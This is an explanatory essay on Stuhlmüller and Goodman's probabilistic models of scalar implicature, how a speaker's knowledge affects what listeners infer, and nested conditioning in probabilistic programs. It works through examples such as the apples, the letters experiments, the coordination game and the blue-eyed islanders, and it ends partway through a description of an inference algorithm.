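# Stuhlmüller and Goodman on implicature and nested reasoning about minds

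## The question behind the papers and the tools they use

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners get from what a sentence literally means to what a speaker means by it. If someone has looked at all three apples on a table and tells you, "Some of the apples are red," you will conclude that at least one is not red. If she had looked at only two, the sentence would have the same literal meaning, but that conclusion would be much less safe. Perhaps both of the apples she saw were red, and she said "some" because she didn't know the color of the third.

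The difference lies in what you believe about the speaker's mind. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people, and to predict their actions from these, theory of mind. Noah Goodman, a psychologist at Stanford, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, then a doctoral student at MIT, asked whether understanding language is a special case of that ability. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) gave a mathematical model of the listener in the apple example. A second paper, on what they called nested conditioning, showed how to write one person's model of another as a computer program.

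### Two accounts of "some"

The approach goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) distinguished what a speaker says from what she implies by saying it, and coined the word "implicature" for what she implies. In one of his examples, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and the speaker answers that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, she says only that the friend has stayed out of prison, but she implies more, perhaps that he is the sort of person who would give in to temptation.

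Grice held that listeners can work this out because they assume conversation is cooperative. They expect each remark to be what the shared purpose of the talk requires at that point. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and listed several maxims under it, two of which bear on the apples. One maxim of Quantity is that speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and one maxim of Quality is that they should not say things for which they lack adequate evidence. Both also apply outside language. If someone mending a car needs four screws, a good helper hands over four, not two or six. Grice wanted to treat talk as "purposive, indeed rational, behavior" and to show that following the maxims is reasonable as well as customary, though he admitted he was uncertain whether this could be done.

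A scalar implicature is the inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one, as from "some" to "not all". Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out the usual Gricean derivation. The speaker said "some" where "all" would have been relevant and more informative. If she had known that "all" was true, she would have said it. She knows whether it is true, so it must be false. The premise that she knows whether "all" is true, which linguists call the competence assumption, fails when she has seen only two of the apples. If both were red, "all" would have been more informative, but she had no adequate evidence for it. A speaker can also cancel the inference without contradiction, as in an example from Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*: "Some of the students passed the exam; indeed, all of them did."

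Other linguists think that grammar produces the inference from "some" to "not all". Chierchia (2017), in *Scalar implicatures and their interface with grammar*, describes a long dispute between the pragmatic approach, which relies only on principles of rational action, and a grammatical approach, which relies on a semantic device called exhaustification. On the grammatical approach, "Some of the apples are red" contains a silent operator that means roughly "only", so the sentence itself means that only some of the apples are red. A good argument for this view comes from "some" inside larger sentences. In "Kim ate some of the cookies or all of them", the words "or all of them" would add nothing unless "some" already meant "some but not all". Yet the speaker has not asserted that Kim ate some but not all, so the listener has no such assertion to reason about. Defenders of the pragmatic approach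 have replies. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe later models that handle certain cases of this type by letting the listener be unsure what the words mean.

Testing whether an implicature depends on what the speaker has seen should help decide between the two approaches, since a self-contained grammatical mechanism has no obvious place for such knowledge. How much it helps depends on the version of the grammatical view. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2012), in *Knowledge and implicature*, the conference version of the paper, called the theory of Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector "moderately modular" and allowed that on such a theory outside knowledge could cancel an implicature. The journal version groups the same theory with the "strongly modular" ones and treats cancellation as an amendment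 that its defenders might make. If the theory does allow cancellation, showing that ignorance cancels the implicature does little to decide between the approaches. A more informative test is whether the implicature weakens by degrees as the speaker's knowledge changes, which requires a theory that makes quantitative predictions.

### From the literal listener to the pragmatic listener

The theory that Goodman and Stuhlmüller use is a rational speech-act model: a pragmatic listener, who infers the state of the world by asking why a sensible speaker chose those words, applies Bayes' rule to a speaker who chooses informative utterances. Here the state is the number of red apples, from 0 to 3, and Bayes' rule reads:

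P(state | words) ∝ P(words | state) × P(state)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener computes the product on the right for each state, then divides each product by the total so that the results sum to 1. P(state) is the prior, his belief before anyone speaks. P(words | state) is the probability that the speaker would choose these words if that were the true state. To estimate it, he needs a theory of how she chooses her words.

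In the theory, called soft-max choice, the speaker picks each utterance with probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility). The optimality parameter, α, measures how reliably she picks the best option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and larger values bring her closer to always picking the best option. She has to average utility over the possible states only when she is unsure which one is true, such as when she hasn't seen every apple.

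Her utility depends on how well the words would inform a literal listener, an imagined listener who rules out only the states in which an utterance is false:

utility = ln P_literal(state | words)

Nobody has to believe that literal listeners exist. Degen calls the literal listener a "dummy" component that connects the reasoning to the dictionary meanings of words. It also gives the reasoning a place to stop. Without it, the listener would have to think about a speaker who thinks about a listener who thinks about a speaker, and so on forever.

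Now suppose the available words are "none", "some" and "all", and "some" is literally true whenever at least one of the three apples is red, even if all three are. A literal listener who hears "all" assigns probability 1 to there being 3 red apples. If he hears "some", he rules out 0 and assigns probability 1/3 to each of 1, 2 and 3.

If a speaker sees three red apples and α = 1, the utility of "all" is ln 1 = 0 and the utility of "some" is ln(1/3), about −1.10. "None" is false, so its utility is minus infinity. Exponentiating these utilities gives weights of 1, 1/3 and 0, so she says "all" with probability 0.75 and "some" with probability 0.25. A speaker who sees one or two red apples always says "some", because it is the only true word available.

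The pragmatic listener infers the state from what the speaker says. With a uniform prior, the listener weights each state by the chance that the speaker would say "some" in that state. The weights for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 1 and 0.25, which sum to 2.25.

| Red apples | Literal listener, on hearing "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener, on hearing "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
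| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

In the model, the fall from 0.33 to 0.11 in the bottom row is the scalar implicature. The calculation has no rule that "some" means "not all", but it still includes Grice's maxims, as Scontras and colleagues point out. A false utterance gets a weight of zero, which captures Quality. Among true utterances, those that fit fewer states get more weight, which captures Quantity. Many versions of the model also subtract a penalty for long or difficult utterances, which captures part of Manner.

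The listener ends up with a degree of belief, whereas the classic derivation gives a yes or no. The strength of that belief depends partly on α. At α = 2 the probability of three red apples drops from 0.11 to about 0.05, and as α grows without limit it approaches zero, the classic answer. Earlier game-theoretic models of conversation assumed that limit, along with much deeper chains of "I think that you think". Goodman and Stuhlmüller keep α finite and the chain short, on the grounds that people are imperfectly rational and reason only a few steps deep.

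It also depends on the prior. Suppose the listener knows the orchard and starts out 70 percent sure that all three apples are red, with 10 percent on each of the other states. After hearing "some", he lowers the probability of three red apples to 0.47, but three is still the most likely number. Real listeners seem to change their beliefs more than this. Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read that someone threw 15 marbles into a pool and that an onlooker reported, "Some of the marbles sank." Because marbles nearly always sink, the simple model predicts that people will still believe that all of them did. Participants concluded instead that some had floated, so the simple model gets this case wrong. The researchers who ran the study made a reasonable patch, which lets listeners decide that they are dealing with an unusual world.

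The implicature should also be stronger for larger sets. When all the apples are red, "some" is a much poorer description of ten apples than of three, and at α = 1 the speaker would choose it with probability 0.09 instead of 0.25. Degen, writing in 2023, knew of no detailed test of this prediction.

The model's predictions also depend on which alternative expressions are included, although Goodman and Stuhlmüller say that how listeners arrive at the alternatives does not matter for their results, provided that there is a set of them with literal meanings. If "some but not all" is added at no extra utterance cost, a speaker who sees one or two red apples will often prefer it. Plain "some" then becomes weaker evidence against three red apples, and the probability of three rises from 0.11 to 0.24. In the classic derivation, the same addition produces a contradiction, because the listener would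 have to deny both "all" and "some but not all", which together exhaust the ways "some" can be true. The probabilistic model avoids this contradiction, and assigning a cost to the longer phrase restores most of the implicature, but the theory does not supply that cost, so the modeller has to choose it.

### The same reasoning about objects

The framework was new when Goodman and Stuhlmüller took it up. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) had applied it to the simpler problem of working out which of several objects a speaker is referring to. For example, a speaker may use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. She says "blue", which literally fits two of the objects equally well. But if she had meant the circle, she could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so the listener should lean towards the blue square.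 With α = 1 and equally noticeable objects, the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

Frank and Goodman tested the parts of their model on separate groups of people, who expressed their confidence by placing bets. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group was told that the speaker had used a word they did not know, and bet on which object the speaker meant. These bets served as the measured prior. A third group heard the actual word and bet on the object. The speaker model's predictions correlated with the first group's bets at 0.98, and the full model's predictions correlated with the third group's at 0.99. The prior alone had a correlation of only 0.19. The 0.99 is partly due to easy cases, in which the word does not fit the object and the model predicts a bet of zero. When Frank and Goodman removed predictions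 of 0 and 100, the correlation was still high, at 0.87.

In that experiment the speaker always knows which object she means. Goodman and Stuhlmüller replaced the object with a state of the world that she may have only partly seen, which lets the model apply to the second apple scenario.

### Programs that make random choices

The calculation above takes a few lines by hand, but richer cases quickly become laborious. A probabilistic program is a program that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over its results. Here is one that tosses two coins:

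```
first  = flip a fair coin
second = flip a fair coin
keep this run only if at least one coin shows heads
return (first, second)
```

Without the third line, a thousand runs would give about 250 of each of the four possible results. The third line throws out the runs with two tails. Of the 750 or so that remain, about 250 show two heads, so the probability of two heads is now one third. This is conditioning: revising a probability distribution by keeping only the possibilities that fit an observation, then renormalising. The literal listener is a program of the same kind:

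```
literal_listener(word):
    red = pick 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely
    keep this run only if word is true of red
    return red
```

Given "some", it returns 1, 2 and 3 equally often, as in the table.

*Church*, a 2008 paper by Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, introduced a programming language for models like these. The language is related to the older Lisp and named after Alonzo Church, a pioneer of the theory of computation. Its `flip` tosses a coin, fair or weighted, and its `query` draws a result from a program subject to a condition. Until then researchers had mostly described each new model in a mixture of prose and mathematics and written the code to compute its predictions by hand. In Church they write down only the model, and general-purpose methods compute the predictions. Because `query` is an ordinary procedure, a programmer can put one inside another. This proved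 very important for modeling reasoning about minds, since nested queries can represent a pragmatic listener who reasons about a speaker who reasons about a literal listener.

Frank and Goodman's one-page report appeared in *Science* in May 2012. The conference version of the implicature paper came out the same year, as did an algorithm by Stuhlmüller and Goodman for computing the predictions of recursive programs of this kind. The journal version of the implicature paper followed in 2013. *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2014) then set out the programming approach to theory of mind; Goodman's CV lists that paper under 2013. Stuhlmüller completed a doctorate at MIT in 2015, with Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum as advisers. The thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, gives a reason for preferring programs to earlier formalisms in this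 area, which is that programs allow conditioning to be part of a model, where before one could only apply it from outside.

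## How a speaker's knowledge changes what a listener infers

In the calculations so far, the speaker has seen every apple. Goodman and Stuhlmüller added a speaker who may have looked at only some of them, and a listener who knows how many she looked at but not what she saw. Their model has four equations, in which s is the true number of red apples, w is the words, a is speaker access (the number of apples she looked at), and o is the number of red apples among those.

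The listener still applies Bayes' rule, but he now takes her access into account:

P_listener(s | w, a) ∝ P_speaker(w | s, a) × P(s)

The speaker makes a soft-max choice. Since she may be unsure of the state, she averages the utility of each utterance over the states she still thinks possible, weighted by her beliefs after seeing o (E stands for this average):

P_speaker(w | o, a) ∝ exp(α × E[U(w; s)])

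Utility is the same as before:

U(w; s) = ln P_literal(s | w)

The listener doesn't know what she saw, so he adds up the possibilities:

P_speaker(w | s, a) = Σ_o P_speaker(w | o, a) × P(o | a, s)

The last term is the probability of an observation when drawing without replacement. If two of the three apples are red and she looks at two at random, she sees two red apples with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3.

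Suppose the speaker has looked at two of the three apples and both are red. If the third were green, "all" would be false and have a utility of minus infinity. Its average utility across the states she considers possible is therefore also minus infinity, so she won't say "all", however likely she thinks it is that the third apple is red. She says "some", as she would after seeing one red apple and one green one.

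Goodman and Stuhlmüller fitted two numbers to their data: a base rate of 0.62 for each object having the property, and α = 3.4. With that base rate, the listener starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.27, 0.44 and 0.24 for 0, 1, 2 and 3 red apples. The paper shows the model's predictions only as graphs, but they can be calculated from the printed equations:

| Words | Apples seen | 1 red | 2 red | 3 red |
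|---|---|---|---|---|
| "some" | 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| "some" | 2 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| "some" | 1 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| "one" | 3 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| "one" | 2 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| "one" | 1 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| "two" | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "two" | 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

When the speaker has seen all three apples, "some" makes it very unlikely that all three are red. When she has seen two, "some" leaves the relative odds of two and three red apples unchanged, so the implicature disappears. When she has seen only one, "some" makes three red apples more likely than before, because a randomly chosen apple is more likely to be red if they all are.

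The number words here have lower-bound meanings, so "one" literally means "at least one". A speaker who has seen two red apples usually says "two", because it rules out more, and says "one" only 20 percent of the time at α = 3.4. So if a speaker has looked at two apples and says "one", she probably saw one red and one green. The listener can nearly rule out three red apples, but the apple she didn't look at may well be red. Goodman and Stuhlmüller call this a partial implicature.

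The model's equations leave a speaker with no usable utterance if she has looked at two apples and found neither red. She can't safely say "none", since the third might be red, and she can't safely say "some" either. The table assumes that she never says "some" or a number word in this case.

### The letters experiments

Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested the model in two experiments, each with 50 online participants. In one scenario, participants read that letters to Laura's company almost always have checks inside and that she received three letters today. They bet $100, divided among the possible numbers of letters with checks, to show how confident they were in each. Laura then said on the phone that she had looked at one, two or three of the letters, and that some of the letters had checks inside. Participants bet again, then bet on whether Laura knew exactly how many had checks. Each participant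 saw each level of access once.

Even when Laura had looked at only two letters, participants put an average of $35 on her knowing the exact number. For their main tests, Goodman and Stuhlmüller therefore kept only trials in which participants put at least $70 on the expected answer about whether she knew it. Of the 50 trials at each level of access, 44 remained for full access, 32 for one letter and 29 for two.

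When the speaker had full access, people bet much less on three checks than on two. With partial access, the two bets did not differ significantly, and Goodman and Stuhlmüller concluded that the speaker's ignorance had canceled the implicature. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on about 30 people can easily miss a real difference. Comparing the final bets on two and three also ignores what people believed at the start. If participants believed that checks were "almost always" present, they would have favored three before hearing "some", and equal bets afterwards would mean that the word had still moved money away from three. (The fitted base rate of 0.62 is oddly low for something that almost always happens.) Comparing bets on three across conditions is safer. They were clearly lower with full access than with either level of partial access, so the implicature did weaken when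 the speaker knew less.

The filter may also have biased the results, because the knowledge question came last. Someone who took "some" to mean "not all" might have concluded that Laura knew about every letter. The filter would then have removed that trial from the partial-access group, making the implicature look weaker there than it was.

The second experiment used number words. The implicature appeared when Laura had full access, but there was no sign of it when she had seen one letter and said "one", or had seen two and said "two". When she had seen two and said "one", people bet significantly more on one check than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. This is the predicted partial implicature, though the result comes from 26 trials.

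Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.96, with a typical error of about $9 in $100. The correlation is inflated by 14 of the 36 averages, which concern states that the literal meaning alone makes impossible or certain. Goodman and Stuhlmüller then put back the excluded trials, used each person's own starting bets, and allowed for the chance that Laura knew more than she had seen. With these changes the correlation was 0.95, which partly addresses the concern about excluding trials. For individual participants, the median correlation was 0.75.

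### What an uncertain speaker would say

*Day 2*, a chapter of an online textbook on modeling pragmatic inference, says that in the model as Goodman and Stuhlmüller implemented it, the speaker draws one state at random from her beliefs and picks her words as if that state were true. The printed equation instead averages over all the states she thinks possible. If she draws a single state, a speaker who has seen two of three apples, both red, would often imagine that the third is red too, and with the fitted values she would say "all" 61 percent of the time.

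The textbook's own program goes further by letting the choice of words influence which state the speaker imagines. In *RSA models with partially informed speakers*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows that such a speaker strongly prefers "all" after seeing two red apples. The word is very informative if it is true, and the model, which no longer enforces Grice's maxim of Quality, does not penalize it for the case in which it is false.

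The listener's conclusions also depend on which rule the speaker follows. When the speaker has seen two apples and says "some", the probability of three red apples is 0.28 under the printed rule, 0.13 if she speaks for one imagined state, and 0.02 under the textbook's program with the paper's literal listener. The last two figures would mean that the listener still draws much of the implicature even though the speaker's knowledge is incomplete. The printed rule better fits the paper's description, in which two and three red apples are about equally likely when the speaker has seen one apple. The printed rule gives 0.47 and 0.38, while the imagined-state rule gives 0.43 and 0.21. The published predictions therefore probably came from the printed equation, but anyone reusing code for this model should check which rule it follows.

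In all of these versions, the listener knows how much the speaker has seen, but in ordinary conversation he often has to guess. *Day 2* extends the model so that he jointly infers how many apples are red and how many she has seen. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she has seen one, two or three apples. With the fitted values, after hearing "some" he still gives a probability of 0.33 to her having seen all three, and the probability that three are red falls only from 0.24 to 0.22. If he starts 90 percent sure that she has seen all three, the probability that three are red falls to 0.04. The competence assumption thus becomes a matter of degree, which improves on the classic derivation.

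But it doesn't explain why the listener should think the speaker is well informed in the first place. Schwarz points out that a listener with no view about what the speaker knows, on hearing that some of the apples are red, would probably conclude that the speaker had seen them all. His own simple models don't predict this, and neither do the textbook's. He suggests that uninformed speakers have better ways to put things. For example, "at least two" signals ignorance, so someone who says just "two" probably knows the number. He reproduced this effect in a simulation, but only with a listener at the top of a chain of six steps, in which speakers and listeners take turns reasoning about each other.

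In their 2013 paper, Goodman and Stuhlmüller took their model's good fit to suggest that one level of reasoning about the other person is psychologically realistic. But they didn't fit a deeper model for comparison, and depth is hard to separate from α. In the full-knowledge example with a uniform prior, a listener with one more level of reasoning and α = 1 gives three red apples a probability of 0.048, the same as a one-level listener with α = 2. Their data show that one level is enough to fit these bets, but not that people stop there.

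### Later tests

Zhang, Bergen and colleagues (2023) replicated the basic effect in *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives*. They ran four preregistered experiments with scenarios like Laura's, three with 240 participants and one with 390, and asked how likely it was that all the items had the property. On average, participants gave "not all" a probability of 61 to 64 percent when the speaker had seen all three items, and 43 to 49 percent when she had seen two.

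The sizes don't match the 2013 model, whose fitted values give "not all" a probability of 99 percent when the speaker has full access. The question was different, so this doesn't directly refute the model, but the fitted values clearly don't carry over between tasks. The effect also seems to depend on how people read the materials. In pilot work for the study, it was absent when the relevant trials weren't mixed with others.

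Zhang and colleagues also tested a new prediction. If a speaker who has looked at two letters tends to use number words, she would probably say "two" if both had checks. When she says "some" instead, the listener should suspect that only one did. With the 2013 values, adding "one", "two" and "three" to the alternatives lowers the probability that all three letters have checks from 0.28 to 0.13. In two of the four experiments, hearing number words in other trials raised "not all" judgments for partly informed speakers and not for fully informed ones, as predicted. A third showed a similar but nonsignificant trend. In the fourth, number words raised the judgments for both kinds of speaker, which the model doesn't predict. Laura had just said that she looked at "2 of the 3 letters", so the 2013 assumption that number words weren't among her alternatives is questionable.

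People seem to use the speaker's knowledge quickly. In Bergen and Grodner's *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences* (2012), participants read at their own pace about speakers who either should know or merely might know whether "all" was true. This difference affected their inferences immediately, but had no effect when the text stated the same meaning literally. The 2013 model can't represent this timing because it evaluates whole utterances. Degen lists the word-by-word nature of language as one of the framework's main open challenges.

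The evidence from children is less direct. In *The development of scalar implicatures*, Papafragou (2023) notes that early studies found children struggling with these inferences until late in development. Ten-year-olds were tested on sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks". Everyone knows that giraffes have long necks, so such sentences can't show whether children take a speaker's ignorance into account.

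Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) say in *Assertion and Belief* that tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots, rarely probe what the speaker knows. Using sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," they asked 12 models what a speaker could say in various states of knowledge and belief, and separately what state a speaker could be in, given what she said. If the models interpreted sentences by reasoning about a speaker, as the first of the four equations requires, the two sets of answers should match. They didn't, although most of the models recognized that the sentences were odd.

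### Is the inference part of grammar?

Goodman and Stuhlmüller took their results as evidence against the grammatical view. They thought that even if its defenders let a speaker's ignorance cancel the implicature, the view would need still more additions to explain the partial implicature for "one".

Fox and Katzir (2020), in *Notes on iterated rationality models of scalar implicatures*, defend the grammatical view and reject this argument. On their account, a sentence with "some" can be read with or without the silent "only", and listeners must decide which reading the speaker intended. Their beliefs about what she knows can affect that decision without being part of either reading's meaning. Fox and Katzir compare this to "Kim saw the student with the telescope", where we use what we know about the world to work out who had the telescope without concluding that syntax contains probabilities.

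This is a good reply, and we can't refute it with average bets. An average of $40 on three letters could come from a population in which everyone is unsure, or from one in which some people rule out three and others don't. The median individual correlation of 0.75 helps only a little to distinguish these cases, because each person saw each condition once.

The partial implicature is harder for the grammatical view to explain. The linguist Irene Heim pointed out in a 2013 class at MIT that "Only one of the three envelopes contains a check" means exactly one, whereas a speaker who has seen two envelopes and says "one" leaves open that there are two. If the speaker's sentence contained a silent "only", the two sentences should mean the same. Fox and Katzir answer that grammar may also contain a silent "I know", so that the sentence means roughly "I only know that one of the envelopes contains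 a check". The speaker would know if both envelopes she saw had checks, so they can't both have them, and three is ruled out. They add that older Gricean theories without probabilities also predict this. So the result supports theories in which the speaker's knowledge matters, but doesn't favor the probabilistic one over the others. Fox and Katzir's reply also has a drawback, since it puts the speaker's knowledge into the grammar.

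Goodman and Stuhlmüller also took their second experiment to support lower-bound meanings for number words. If "one" meant exactly one of the three letters, Laura couldn't honestly say it after finding one check in two letters. But she might mean exactly one of the letters she had looked at. With the fitted base rate, that reading gives probabilities of 0.38, 0.62 and 0 for one, two and three checks, against the model's 0.33, 0.59 and 0.09, so the two accounts differ mainly in the small probability of three. The results for "some" count a little against this reading. "Some but not all of the letters I looked at" would also have ruled out three, yet people who thought Laura had seen only two letters bet on three about as much as on two.

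A more direct test is whether people ever hear "not all" from a speaker who can't know it. In *The Cost of the Epistemic Step*, Spychalska, Reimer and colleagues (2021) showed participants four cards face up and two face down, and asked whether a speaker's descriptions were appropriate given what she could see. When all four visible cards showed apples, 33 of 44 people accepted both the sentence that "some cards on the table" contain apples and the one that "some cards in the game" do, so they drew no implicature. The other 11 rejected the sentence about the table. Ten of them accepted the one about the game, where the speaker couldn't know about every card, and only one rejected both. Grice's account predicts this pattern. An average across all participants would hide the split between those who drew the implicature and those who didn't.

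Spychalska and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Dieuleveut, Chemla and Spector that points the other way. In up to 45 percent of responses, participants judged that a player who could see only some of the cards could not say "some of the cards are hearts", even though all of them were. That favors the grammatical view, unless participants thought that the player would mislead listeners into believing that she had seen every card. Hearing "not all" from an ignorant speaker is good evidence for a grammatical reading, but not hearing it is weaker evidence against that view, because a defender can say that the silent "only" was not active.

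Listeners could also use both a module and a Gricean calculation. Schwarz, in *RSA models of scalar implicature*, thinks that the step from "some" to "not all" is easy and automatic, that working out that "blue" means the blue square takes effort, and that a single value of α can't explain the difference. He suggests that a dedicated module may compute the common implicatures, perhaps ignoring what the speaker is likely to know. The replicated effect of access suggests that any such module would have to take the speaker's knowledge as an input.

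Fox and Katzir think the useful evidence is which implicatures each theory can derive from more complex sentences. The 2013 model is at a disadvantage here. In *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2014) acknowledge that models of this type can't derive certain implicatures inside larger sentences unless the listener is also unsure what the words mean.

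## Representing one mind's model of another as a program

In the model of "some", a listener imagines a speaker, who imagines a literal listener. In *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, Stuhlmüller and Goodman treat conversation as one instance of this nested reasoning, which also occurs in games, logic puzzles and attempts to meet a friend.

Stuhlmüller and Goodman's central idea is that a model can contain conditioning, which in earlier formalisms was only applied from outside the model. A Bayesian network, for example, is a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Someone who has built a network linking rain, sprinklers and wet grass can condition it on the grass being wet and work out the probability of rain, but the network doesn't represent a neighbor who looks at the same grass and draws her own conclusion. A probabilistic program can represent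 both the rain and the neighbor's inference.

In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) cite the 2014 paper for this advantage. They give an example that they say no single Bayesian network can represent. Zoe runs into Ali at a bar and infers that he probably works nearby. The next day she wants to meet him again, so she picks a bar close to where she thinks he works. Her choice depends on the result of her inference, so a model of her choice has to contain that inference.

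The technique also works for things without minds. *Inference about inference*, a chapter of the online textbook probmods, which uses Church, starts with a factory where a tester of unknown strictness removes faulty widgets. The model of the factory includes the tester as a condition.

### Why nesting differs from one big condition

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.9, and Ann thinks the two equally likely. Ben flips the coin twice. If the flips differ, he starts again, and once they match he reports which face came up. Ann wants to predict his report:

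```
ben(weight):
    first  = flip a coin with this weight
    second = flip a coin with this weight
    keep this run only if first and second match
    return first

ann():
    weight = pick 0.5 or 0.9, each equally likely
    return ben(weight)
```

With the fair coin, two heads and two tails are equally likely, so Ben reports heads half the time. With the other coin, two heads have probability 0.81 and two tails 0.01, so he reports heads with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Ann averages the two cases and gets a probability of about 0.74 that Ben reports heads. Her belief about the coin stays at 50–50, because Ben eventually gets a match whichever coin he has.

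If a programmer flattens the model by moving Ben's three lines into Ann's program, the condition applies to everything, including the choice of coin. The biased coin produces a match 82 percent of the time and the fair one 50 percent, so Ann's beliefs shift to 0.38 for the fair coin and 0.62 for the biased one, and the probability of heads rises to 0.80. This would be the right answer to a different problem, in which Ann learns that Ben's first two flips happened to match.

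The two calculations divide at different points:

nested: P(heads) = Σ_w P(w) × [P(two heads | w) / P(match | w)]

flattened: P(heads) = [Σ_w P(w) × P(two heads | w)] / [Σ_w P(w) × P(match | w)]

Ann can still learn about the coin from Ben, but only from what he tells her. If he reports heads, she conditions on that report, and her probability for the biased coin rises to 0.66. A pragmatic listener likewise conditions on a speaker's words.

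In the nested formula, P(match | w) is the inner normalising constant, and it makes sampling hard. Common sampling methods avoid computing a normalising constant because they only compare possibilities with one another, and a constant shared by all of them cancels. Here each weight has its own constant, so the constants don't cancel. Two weights require only two easy sums, but if the weight could be any number between 0 and 1, there would be infinitely many constants to work out.

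### Two people trying to meet

One of the paper's examples is a coordination game inspired by the economist Thomas Schelling. Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two bars but can't communicate. Each knows that one bar is a little more popular, and each imagines what the other will do:

```
alice(depth):
    bar = pick a bar, the popular one with probability 0.55
    if depth > 0, keep this run only if bar equals bob(depth - 1)
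    return bar
```

Bob's program is the same with the names swapped. At depth 0, Alice just follows the prior. At each further level, she multiplies the prior probability of each bar by the probability that Bob goes there, then renormalises. The odds in favor of the popular bar therefore grow by a factor of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, per level. (The 0.55 is only illustrative.)

| Levels of reasoning | Probability of the popular bar | Chance of meeting if both reason this deeply |
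|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Deep enough reasoning turns a slight preference into a strong one, but the last column shows that the popular bar takes ten levels to reach 0.90. If people reason only a step or two deep, most of their success at coordinating in this model has to come from a strong shared prior or a sharper choice rule. Alice's rule is soft. Apart from the prior, it amounts to soft-max choice with α = 1 and a utility equal to the logarithm of her chance of meeting Bob. If she always went where Bob was more likely to be, one level would be enough.

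"Depth" can also mean different things in different code. In *Schelling coordination game in Picat*, Kjellerstrand translated a Church version of the game and tried a prior of 0.6. The program estimated the probability of the better bar at 0.78 for depth 1 and 0.89 for depth 2. The rule above gives 0.77 and 0.88 for two and four levels, so one unit of depth in that program seems to cover a step of reasoning by each person.

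### Games and islanders

In a turn-taking game, a player has to predict the opponent's reply, which depends on the opponent's prediction of the player's next move, and so on to the end of the game. Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a general program for approximately optimal players and applied it to tic-tac-toe. The rules of the game and the description of the players are separate parts of the program, so a researcher can change either one alone, for instance to study a player who tries to mislead.

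A smaller game shows what "approximately optimal" adds. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing three stones loses to a perfect opponent whatever she does, so under standard game theory she has no reason to prefer either move. Suppose instead that both players use soft-max choice with α = 2, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If she takes two stones, her opponent takes the last one and wins. If she takes one, her opponent faces two stones and has a 12 percent chance of mistakenly taking only one, which leaves her the last stone. So she should take one, and the model predicts that she is more likely to do so than to take two.

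The blue-eyed islanders puzzle needs deeper nesting. Everyone on an island can see everyone else's eyes but not their own, and nobody may discuss eye color. Anyone who works out their own eye color must announce it at noon and leave. One day a visitor tells the whole tribe that at least one of them has blue eyes.

If only one islander has blue eyes, she sees no others and leaves on the first day. If there are two, each sees one blue-eyed person and waits to see whether that person leaves. When nobody does, both realize they have blue eyes too, and they leave on the second day. By the same reasoning, four blue-eyed islanders all leave on the fourth day. At each step, the islanders reason from what others failed to infer the day before, so the program for one day contains conditioned programs for all the previous days.

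In the usual logical version, one islander's mistake can ruin everyone's reasoning. The probabilistic program can handle mistakes with one more line of code, as in a variant where islanders announce by accident 10 percent of the time.

Suppose such a line makes islanders who don't know their eye color announce by accident on 10 percent of days. There are two blue-eyed islanders, Mia and Tom, and Tom announces on the first day. Without accidents, Mia would be certain that her eyes are not blue, since otherwise Tom couldn't have known his own eye color. With accidents, and starting from even odds, she gives that conclusion a probability of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. She is still wrong, but because she isn't certain, she can change her mind later.

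### Computing the answers

The simplest way to run these programs is rejection sampling, which means discarding runs that fail the condition and trying again. Nesting makes this very slow. In the bar game, Alice's and Bob's choices match about half the time, so each level needs nearly two tries on average, and every try runs all the levels below it. Producing one sample takes about 650 runs of the bottom level with ten levels, and about 280,000 with twenty.

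But each level has only two possible answers, so a program could find their two probabilities once, store them, and reuse them. Solving each subproblem once and reusing the answer is called dynamic programming. In *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012) worked out how to do this automatically for any program with discrete random choices, as long as the computation is small enough.

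Their algorithm starts from an interpreter, the software that carries out a program by calling itself on smaller and smaller pieces of it. It has four steps:

1. It runs the interpreter but takes control whenever the interpreter makes a random choice, calls itself or returns a value. At a random choice, it follows every branch and records the probabilities, where a sampler would follow only one.
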